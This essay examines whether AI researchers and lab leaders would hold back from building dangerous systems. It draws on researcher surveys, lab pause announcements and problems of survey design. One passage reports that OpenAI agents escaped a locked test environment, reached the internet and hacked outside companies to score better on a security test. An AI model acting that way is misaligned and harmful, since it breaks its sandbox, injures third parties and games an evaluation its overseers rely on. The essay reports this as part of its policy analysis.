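# Would AI researchers and lab leaders refrain from building dangerous systems? The evidence on attitudes, conduct and effect

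## What it means to refrain, and who would have to do it

Restraint in AI development means declining to build a system one could build, or pausing work on it, because one thinks it is dangerous. Scientists and company leaders disagree about how far the public can rely on developers of advanced AI to show such restraint. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, expressed confidence in them in June 2023, telling a press event in Paris that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*).

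A good deal of policy depends on whether he was right. If most builders would stop when they found a serious danger, governments could leave more of the judgement to them. If the few who carry on can produce the same system a little later, the majority's restraint may change little, and control has to come from outside. Both conditions can hold at once, so a profession made up mostly of careful people can still build a dangerous system.

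The systems in question come from frontier labs, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable general AI models. A lab first pre-trains a model by running a learning procedure over an enormous body of data. It then trains the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the staff's work into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting results, deciding what to try next). Some of that research aims to make systems more able (capability research), and some aims to make them reliable, controllable and in line with what people intend (safety research). The two are hard to separate in practice. In *An Alien Mind*,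 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that his company's concrete progress on safety had generally been intertwined with progress in AI as a whole.

In 2026 the labs said they may be close to automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and so speed up their own development. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full automated researcher by March 2028. It says people still set the research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

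Automation matters for restraint because many of the dangers that lab staff now describe would come from it, and because a lab loses less when someone refuses to do work that software can do instead. Frontier companies employ thousands of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that once AI systems match experts at AI research, at running costs like today's, one such company could have enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of researchers.

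### Who can stop what

Individual researchers, lab leaders, companies and states could all refrain, or make others refrain, but their powers differ greatly. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects them.

A researcher can withhold their own labour and warn others. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pre-training at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, accused the labs of "gambling with our lives". Resigning gave Coxon no say in whether the next training run went ahead, and Anthropic could still hire someone else for the role, an effect known as replacement.

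Lab leaders can stop a training run. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January to deal with safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). But commitments that leaders and their investors have already made constrain these decisions. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026, and many of those agreements run for years. A chief executive who wants to pause has to pay for idle or redirected machines and explain the delay to shareholders.

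A company can halt all of its own projects but not its rivals'. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that the outside evaluators who test its models can examine them and give warnings but have no power to stop anything.

States can compel companies, but only within their borders. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. That order restricted who could use finished models. Chan and colleagues list powers that would restrict development itself. A government could limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period, or prepare to pause particular research workloads inside data centres. They also warn that a badly drafted power like this could let a government slow every company except a favoured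 one.

### Four rungs from belief to refusal

People who ask whether AI researchers "care about safety" often conflate four levels of commitment. The lowest is believing that the risk is serious. The second is favouring a slower pace of development. The third is a stated intention, which is what a person says they would do if an employer asked them to work on a dangerous system. The highest is refusal that requires a sacrifice, where a researcher turns down the work or leaves the job, or a company gives up part of its lead.

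A person can believe for years that AI is dangerous without refusing to build it. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests safety methods, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, Rosenbacke and colleagues report, and he stayed at the company. Someone who does safety research may believe that leaving would make matters worse, so staying is not hypocritical. But we can't infer from a person's beliefs, even alarming ones, that they will refuse to do the work.

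Supporting a policy doesn't guarantee acting on it, either. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on September 12, 2026. Earlier that week Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, had complained about technology companies that say one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example, reported in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Because the example concerns audits rather than pace, it doesn't show that OpenAI broke a promise to slow down, but it does suggest waiting to see what labs do before giving them much credit for an endorsement.

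Invented numbers show how much the answer depends on the rung. Take 1,000 researchers, of whom 70% think a certain risk serious. Suppose that 30% of those 700 say they would refuse to work on the system in question, which makes 210 people. Suppose, finally, that a third of the 210 follow through when refusing means losing salary, shares and colleagues. Then 70 people refuse:

0.70 × 0.30 × 1/3 = 0.07, or 7%.

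A journalist could report the same workforce as 70% worried, 21% willing to refuse, or 7% refusing, and each figure would be correct. Because concern is already high, raising it further would add few refusals. If the share who think the risk serious rose from 70% to 90% and the other two fractions stayed the same, refusals would rise from 7% to 9%. If instead two thirds of the willing followed through, rather than one third, refusals would double to 14%.

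People don't always fit the ladder neatly. One person may want a slower pace because of job losses but think catastrophe unlikely, and another may refuse military work on principle without having a view on the risk of AI in general. The sum also leaves out the policy preference, because a researcher can favour a slower pace for the whole industry without promising to do anything personally.

### The trouble with "dangerous"

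Almost nobody builds something they themselves think is too dangerous on balance. Most researchers can sincerely say they would not build a dangerous AI system, whatever they are working on, because they do not consider their own project dangerous. LeCun's remark is hard to dispute for the same reason. The real disagreement is over which systems are dangerous, and it explains much of what observers tend to attribute to conscience or a lack of it.

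"Dangerous" has an absolute and a comparative sense. A system is dangerous in the absolute sense if it carries a real chance of disaster, and too dangerous to build if building it is worse than leaving it unbuilt, given the benefits and what competitors will do anyway. Pachocki accepts that the models his company is working towards are dangerous in the first sense, but does not conclude that they are too dangerous to build. He believes that no lab has solved alignment (getting an AI to try to do the right thing) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. In the same essay, he says the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need them against the dangers posed by other AI, but he adds that this need must not become an excuse for recklessness. A critic may think Pachocki strikes the wrong balance,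 but he would not be building something that he judges, all things considered, better left unbuilt.

Builders also disagree about the facts. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 in-depth interviews, found that researchers in frontier labs regularly discussed self-improving AI with colleagues, with their superiors' encouragement, while academics were systematically sceptical. Twenty-five interviews are too few to establish how common either view is, but they show that well-informed people can differ on whether the main feared event is realistically possible.

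The technical evidence allows for that difference. Chan and colleagues describe a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort, which determines whether progress would speed up or slow down once AI did all of its own research. Each improvement would enlarge the automated workforce, but later improvements would be harder to find. If *r* is below 1, progress gradually slows. If it equals 1, progress holds its pace, and above 1 it accelerates. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. But the estimates are very uncertain, and it is unclear whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold progress back. Two researchers with the same morals could therefore disagree about whether a planned system is dangerous because only one of them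 expects that shortage to limit progress.

One way to define "dangerous" in advance is to set a red line, a capability that no lab may build past. Without one, builders decide for themselves what is too dangerous. The interviewed researchers were sceptical of red lines as a way of governing AI and preferred measures based on transparency.

That judgement can also come too late. Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. LeCun's rule depends on builders discovering the danger before they build, but a lab may discover it by building. LeCun partly answered this in the same talk by pointing out that turbojets did not exist in 1930 and that engineers later made them extremely reliable. On that view, a danger found during development is a fault to repair, and an engineer who repairs it and carries on has behaved responsibly. The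 comparison depends on whether a lab can contain a faulty model while repairing it.

### Alone, or only if others do

Unilateral restraint means that one person, company or country holds back regardless of what others do. Conditional restraint, which can sound the same in a headline, is a promise to hold back if enough others do too.

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. That would require several well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop on the same terms, with each able to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Anthropic concedes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It wrote that a unilateral pause is possible at once but "accomplishes much less", because it would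 mainly change which company is in front.

Many employees reason in the same way. In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab workers signed a petition asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem behind their request: everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. The fear is that holdouts will keep building when others stop.

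A conditional promise is hard to test because sincere and insincere companies behave the same way until the condition is met. Unilateral acts, even small ones, are better evidence. Amodei presented Anthropic's November delay as a precaution and said that no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted it. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which drops the condition about rivals but leaves OpenAI to decide what is needed.

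### Not building and not releasing

Withholding a finished model from the public is a weaker form of restraint than never training it, because the lab can still use the model. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams about Mythos Preview, a model it had not released. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with it as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain is somewhat smaller, but even a much smaller gain would mean that an unreleased model was helping to build its successors.

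An unreleased model can also do harm directly, which a decision not to release it would not prevent. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a security test. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that an unreleased model was involved and that OpenAI paused frontier training afterwards.

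Labs can take several partial measures between never training a model and only keeping it from customers. Amodei promised that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for capability research. This limits internal use but not training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while some other work resumed under tighter controls.

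OpenAI's own figures show why the scope of a pause matters. On August 7, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined work on that model to more secure environments. In the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed.

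## What large surveys of AI researchers find about risk and pace

Several research groups have sent questionnaires to thousands of AI researchers. The answers are the best evidence on how serious researchers think the risk is and how fast they want the technology to move, but they don't measure willingness to refuse to build dangerous systems. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues came closer by asking about military projects, but the larger surveys since then have covered forecasts and opinions.

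Most of the answers are also old for this field. The two largest surveys ran in October 2023 and the summer of 2024, well before Claude wrote most of Anthropic's code or OpenAI's agents hacked outside companies.

### How likely researchers think a disaster is

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. In October 2023 it invited everyone it could reach who had published in 2022 at one of five leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports 2,778 responses, or 15% of the working addresses. AI Impacts offered each respondent $50, and its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people already worried about risk.

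For the central question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist one day. AI Impacts defined this as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5% and the best 10%. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 57.8% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least 5%, about 38% gave it at least 10%, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

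About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Researchers who are optimistic about AI therefore don't necessarily think it is safe.

AI Impacts also asked about extinction more directly, giving each respondent one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

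| What the question named as the cause | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. In the first version, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. The medians are also slightly inconsistent, because the median for extinction through losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, which includes it. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the wording probably made some difference, and "about 5%" is best treated as a rough figure.

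Seniority made little difference to the answers. AI Impacts found that 56.3% of respondents with more than 10,000 citations put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, almost the same share as in the whole sample. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among respondents who had worked in their field for twenty years or more.

Researchers also did not become more pessimistic about these risks when AI progress sped up. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and prominent scientists signed two open letters about the dangers of AI. The combined forecast for when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet Grace and colleagues found that the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, while the median answers to the extinction questions did not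 change. So we shouldn't assume that the events of 2026 have made researchers much more fearful, although those events included attacks by AI agents, which nobody had seen in 2023.

In 2023 researchers were divided over the danger that lab staff now stress most, a runaway acceleration once AI systems do AI research. AI Impacts presented 299 respondents with the argument that such a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Many of them probably regarded the question as remote, since their combined forecast was that AI would not be able to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper until about 2042, 19 years later. OpenAI now hopes to have a full automated researcher by March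 2028.

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. In July 2025 a forum user asked for recent results (AlexChalk (2025), in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*), and Katja Grace, who leads the series, replied that the 2024 results "should be out soon". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods also said they were "coming soon". Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the journal version of the study, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2025, but it covers only the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Other writers therefore still use the old numbers. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, cites the 2047 date among its key findings. The 5% figure likewise reflects what researchers thought in October 2023.

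### What worries them most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), a team at University College London (UCL), argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as forecasters and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The team also made a political complaint when it released its first results in 2025, writing that researchers' views were being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people" (Tech Brew, 2025).

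The team drew its sample from people who had posted AI papers to a large preprint archive between January 2020 and February 2024. It invited 99,516 of them in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the rest in industry or government. A quarter worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China.

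Of the researchers, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweigh the risks or that the two are about equal, and 9% thought the risks greater. Among the British public, the Office for National Statistics had found figures of 57% and 28% in 2023. These results show that AI researchers view their technology more favourably than other people do. But the 87% includes people who think AI will do as much harm as good, as well as people who expect large benefits together with a small chance of catastrophe, as many of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey did.

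A survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, published in 2025, separates these attitudes better. It used latent profile analysis, which groups respondents by the pattern of their answers. According to a summary by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group of scientists, 40.9%, was "ambivalent", meaning that they saw high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2% of the public. Another 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive, against 4.4% of the public, and 9.5% were sceptical, against 25.3%. The scientists were more enthusiastic than the public, but about twice as many of them were ambivalent as were simply positive.

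The UCL survey's best-known result comes from the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry, at only 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). About 126 people (3.4%) mentioned existential risk, the danger that AI causes human extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe.

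*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article for the research programme Responsible AI UK, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". The data don't support so broad a conclusion. The survey found that few researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry, but respondents could name only one, so those who chose another may also be concerned about existential risk.

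The existential risk figure also depends on how the team drew its categories. It had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the disempowerment category was about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems grow more capable, which is close to the outcome that AI Impacts had grouped with extinction. Adding these four categories to existential risk gives 12%. That is an upper limit, since one answer could fall into several categories and some respondents may have had milder problems in mind. Even 12% is a small minority, and it is much smaller than the total from pooling the categories about use in the same way. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

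University and industry researchers differed less than one might expect. Those in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype (7% against 4%) or jobs (9% against 7%) as their greatest worry, and less likely to name environmental damage (almost none, against 2%). The two groups were close on other subjects. For instance, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers thought companies should train models only on material whose creators had given explicit permission. O'Donovan and colleagues don't include existential risk among the sector differences they report. The survey counts any firm that employs people who write AI papers as "industry", so the comparison is weak evidence about frontier labs in particular.

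### How 5% and 3% can both be true

In the AI Impacts survey, 57.8% of researchers gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 5% chance, while only about 3% of respondents to the UCL survey named existential risk as their biggest worry. These results don't contradict each other, because AI Impacts asked how likely the outcome was and the UCL team asked people to choose one worry above all others. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% but is certain that AI is already flooding the internet with falsehoods might well choose misinformation.

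The two teams also led respondents to think about different periods. AI Impacts told its respondents to imagine machines that surpass people at everything, and asked about the long run. In mid-2024, before the first reasoning models, the UCL team asked about "AI", and many respondents complained about the systems they knew. One worried that AI "can very confidently convey wrong information".

Researchers could sincerely believe the 5% figure without putting extinction at the top of their list of worries. There is little reason to think that people rank their worries by multiplying probability by harm. Most of us worry more about what is already happening, or about what we can influence, than about a remote catastrophe. A sceptic who takes the UCL results to suggest that few researchers mean the 5% is assuming that they do rank worries this way, in which case extinction would come first: 5%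 of eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths, more than anyone expects from fake news.

The AI Impacts data partly support the sceptic. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of extinction risk was also 5%. Grace uses this as evidence that people already alarmed about AI did not push up the overall median by answering in greater numbers, and it is good evidence for that. But it also means that many respondents gave an estimate without having thought much about the subject, and such an estimate is a weak reason to expect anyone to turn down work.

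The kind of harm researchers have in mind may be a better guide to their restraint than the number is. Someone who mainly fears losing control of a system has a reason not to build it, while someone who mainly fears criminals has a reason to restrict who can use it but may see no harm in training it. The UCL answers focus heavily on bad uses. O'Donovan and colleagues see in them some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for how it uses the results. However, two thirds of the same respondents would hold the makers of AI systems accountable for what those systems do in the world. This suggests that many would accept blame afterwards, but it doesn't show that they would agree to stop beforehand.

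### What researchers want done

Researchers agree most about safety research. AI Impacts asked 1,329 people how much society should prioritise it compared with now. About 36% said "more" and 34% said "much more", which add up to the widely quoted 70%, while 8% wanted less.

Promoting safety research is a popular policy partly because respondents can support it and carry on with capability research. AI Impacts defined safety research as any AI-related work aimed mainly at reducing risk rather than improving capabilities, and its examples included research on making models easier to interpret and on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. Respondents were also more likely to call the alignment problem important than to put it first. After reading a summary of the problem, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, but only 31% said working on it today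 was more valuable than working on other problems in AI, and 30% said it was less valuable.

On pace, the profession was split. AI Impacts asked 675 people which speed of AI progress worldwide, over five years, "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future". The answers were:

| Preferred speed | Share |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
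| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

In total, 34.7% wanted slower progress and 38.4% wanted faster. With 675 answers, chance could easily produce a gap of that size between two equally large groups, so the survey doesn't show which view was more common. But support for a large slowdown was rare in 2023, and three times as many people wanted progress to go much faster as wanted it to go much slower.

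Respondents also had to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally", so the 34.7% measures support for a slowdown that everyone joins. Some of the same people might oppose slowing their own laboratory while its rivals continued at full speed, which is the problem behind the July 2026 petition by lab staff, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with broadly human-level abilities, is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues found that those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% against 1%), but also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The worried and the impatient respondents may be different people. Still, believing AGI is inevitable went together with wanting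 speed at least as much as with wanting caution, and that belief gives a person less reason to hold back from building it.

A 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, had 475 respondents. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, and 23% chose the reverse. This result may overstate respondents' preference for caution. They could decide for themselves what was "acceptable", and almost any developer would describe their own product that way. Many also had little to give up by choosing as they did, because people who think AGI is out of reach can easily agree not to pursue it. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

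Experts' support for regulation may be more telling, since it would bind their own field. The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 1,013 AI experts found them more optimistic about the technology than the American public, but, as O'Donovan and colleagues report, both groups wanted more regulation. Experts who want rules may still expect to build whatever the rules permit, but their support suggests that many of them, unlike LeCun, would not leave the matter to developers' judgement.

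Opinion on pace may have moved since these surveys. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (November 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, compared with the 34.7% who preferred slower progress in 2023. Researchers may have changed their minds after the incidents of 2026, but the difference may also be due to how the questions were worded. AI Impacts had asked about AI progress in general and offered no option to stop, and a researcher who wants faster progress in medical imaging may well want the frontier labs to slow down.

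## How survey design shapes the answers, and how lab staff could be asked

Even when opinions stay the same, survey results can change depending on who receives the questionnaire, who answers, how the questions are phrased and whether people feel safe telling the truth. The large surveys of AI researchers have weaknesses in all four areas, though some are less serious than critics suggest. A survey asking lab staff whether they would refuse to build something would face harder versions of the same problems, because it would have to reach a small group of people with a lot to lose.

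### Who receives the questionnaire

No public list of AI researchers exists, so survey teams build a sampling frame (the list of people they may invite) from the names on published papers. AI Impacts used five conferences and a journal. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) used two of those conferences and received 524 responses from 2,652 people contacted. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) also relied on conference authors, 582 in total. The UCL team chose a preprint archive because people in companies and government use it too, but most respondents were still academics.

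Lists of published authors are a poor guide to who works at frontier labs. Many authors will never work on a frontier model, while an engineer who spends the year keeping a large training run going may publish nothing. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. Her complaint is fair for a survey of the whole profession, but including those conferences would probably add few of the people who run frontier training.

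Surveys that reach company staff tend to reach few of them. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a pilot study of working conditions in AI, had 67 respondents from Google DeepMind, 42 from Google and 30 from Apple. Every other company had too few respondents for the study to report its results and keep them anonymous. Google DeepMind had slightly better scores, but even with 67 respondents the difference could have been due to chance. O’Donovan and colleagues expect access to get worse as companies do a growing share of AI research, because companies have more reason for secrecy.

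### What the missing answers could hide

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. It could in principle be large in the UCL survey. The team invited 99,516 people, of whom 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. The team kept only the 4,260 who had also ticked a consent box.

Among those 4,260, 9% (about 383 people) thought the risks of AI outweigh the benefits. The share among all 99,516 people invited could be anywhere from 0.4%, if none of the 95,256 who didn't respond agree, to 96%, if all of them do. We can't narrow that range without assuming something about the people who didn't respond. The range is also very wide for the AI Impacts survey, even though its response rate was higher, at 15%. Of its respondents, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but the share among all the researchers it contacted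 could be anywhere from 9% to 94%.

The extremes are implausible, so it is more useful to work out how strongly people's opinions would have to affect their willingness to answer. People who think the risks are greater would have to have responded at about 40% of everyone else's rate for the true UCL figure to be 20% rather than 9%, and at a tenth of everyone else's rate for it to be 50%. The first gap is large but conceivable, since AI Impacts found that women answered its 2023 survey at only about 66% of the average rate. The second is hard to believe unless something about the invitation put worried people off.

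Survey teams can make such gaps less likely. AI Impacts paid respondents, sent many reminders and kept its invitation vague. In 2022 its response rate rose from 8–9% to about 17% after the reminders, so a single email would have missed about half of the respondents. The UCL team sent two reminders, did not pay respondents, and acknowledges that some self-selection is likely.

Surveyors can also check for non-response bias afterwards. AI Impacts compared response rates across groups and checked whether groups with low rates held different opinions. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but made up only about a tenth of the researchers contacted. People who had taken their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and gave higher estimates of extinction risk, so their lower response rate would have made the results slightly too optimistic. These checks suggest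 little bias from the groups AI Impacts could identify, but they can't rule out a difference in opinion between researchers of the same sex, age and background who responded and those who didn't.

Some people decline surveys because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific society, told Scientific American that he read the AI Impacts questions and decided not to take part because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts estimates that about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, including them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 57.8% to about 49%, which would weaken the finding but not overturn it.

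In the 2023 survey, 95% of respondents reached the end. Only 73% did in 2022, according to Grace and colleagues. Grace reported in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017) that only three quarters of those who agreed to take part in the 2016 survey reached the question about extinction. Comparisons between rounds are therefore less reliable than the 2023 results.

### Whether asking about extinction suggests it

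Dietterich objected mainly to the wording. He argued that asking for the probability of human extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. He also argued that some questions required respondents to assume that machines able to outperform people at everything will one day exist. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, partly because the questions did not specify how extinction would happen. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders who campaign on existential risk.

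AI Impacts replies that half of its respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. It also says that it had little reason to please funders because it raised money without much trouble, and that, to reduce bias, it spent much of the money on paying respondents. Grace argues that the answers are worth having even if they are poor forecasts, because people used to claim that nobody working in AI was worried.

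A researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of extinction doesn't show that the researcher otherwise thinks about the risk. But respondents were free to write zero, so their answers do refute the claim that almost everyone in the field dismisses the danger.

The wording of a question can change how high an estimate people give. The most extreme example is a 2023 study in which Karger and colleagues asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5%. They then gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

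AI researchers are probably less suggestible. An employee of the institute that ran the study said in the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among experts, who mostly had views already. AI Impacts adds that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. It also found that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those from respondents who had not. Nobody seems to have repeated the lightning experiment with AI researchers, though doing so would be cheap and would settle the matter.

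Even so, AI Impacts measured large wording effects among its own respondents. It asked half of them when high-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of existing, and the other half how likely it was to exist by a given year. The 50% point was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 with the second. When AI Impacts asked about automating all occupations rather than all tasks, the combined forecast was about 70 years later, although the two events are nearly the same.

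Questions about conduct can also have this problem. Dreksler and colleagues found that 68% of AI researchers agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now against the risks of AI with subjective experience, although the statement didn't say what the risks were or who faced them. Only 17% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, and 59% disagreed. A survey that asked lab staff whether they would "act responsibly" towards a dangerous system would get similarly high agreement but reveal little about who would stop work.

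### Answers that staff may not want to give

Lab employees have reasons to be careful about what they say. In 2024, OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign broad agreements not to criticise the company or else lose their vested shares (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). It dropped the threat after an outcry. By then, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Many employees still prefer not to be named. In a copy of the signature list for *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 petition by lab staff, 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous, although its request was modest.

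Journalists can offer lab staff anonymity, but they can't use anonymous sources to estimate what share of staff hold a view. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. That is good evidence that the fear exists inside the labs, but people who talk to reporters are likely to be unusually worried.

A percentage is also hard to interpret when the poll behind it is badly described. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a Movchan Agency finding that 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings. But the question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so someone who kept quiet about doubts over a sales claim would count. The article also doesn't explain how the agency found its respondents or how it defined an AI worker.

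An employee who fears being identified might hide a willingness to refuse dangerous work, while one who wants to look responsible might exaggerate it. Asking directly could therefore produce an estimate that is too low or too high. Social scientists have two well-known methods that make it safer to answer honestly. Both hide each person's answer but still allow an estimate for the group.

In a list experiment, respondents see several statements and say only how many are true of them. A random half see a short list of harmless statements, such as "I worked last weekend" and "I have moved house this year". The other half see the same list plus the sensitive statement, for example "I would refuse to work on this project". If the average count is 1.9 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, the difference of 0.3 implies that 30% would refuse. *Understanding Labor Market Discrimination Against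 Transgender People* (2022), which used the method, gives its three assumptions: assignment is random, the extra statement does not change how people answer the others, and nobody lies about the sensitive one. The harmless statements must also be chosen carefully, because anyone who counts every statement as true reveals their sensitive answer.

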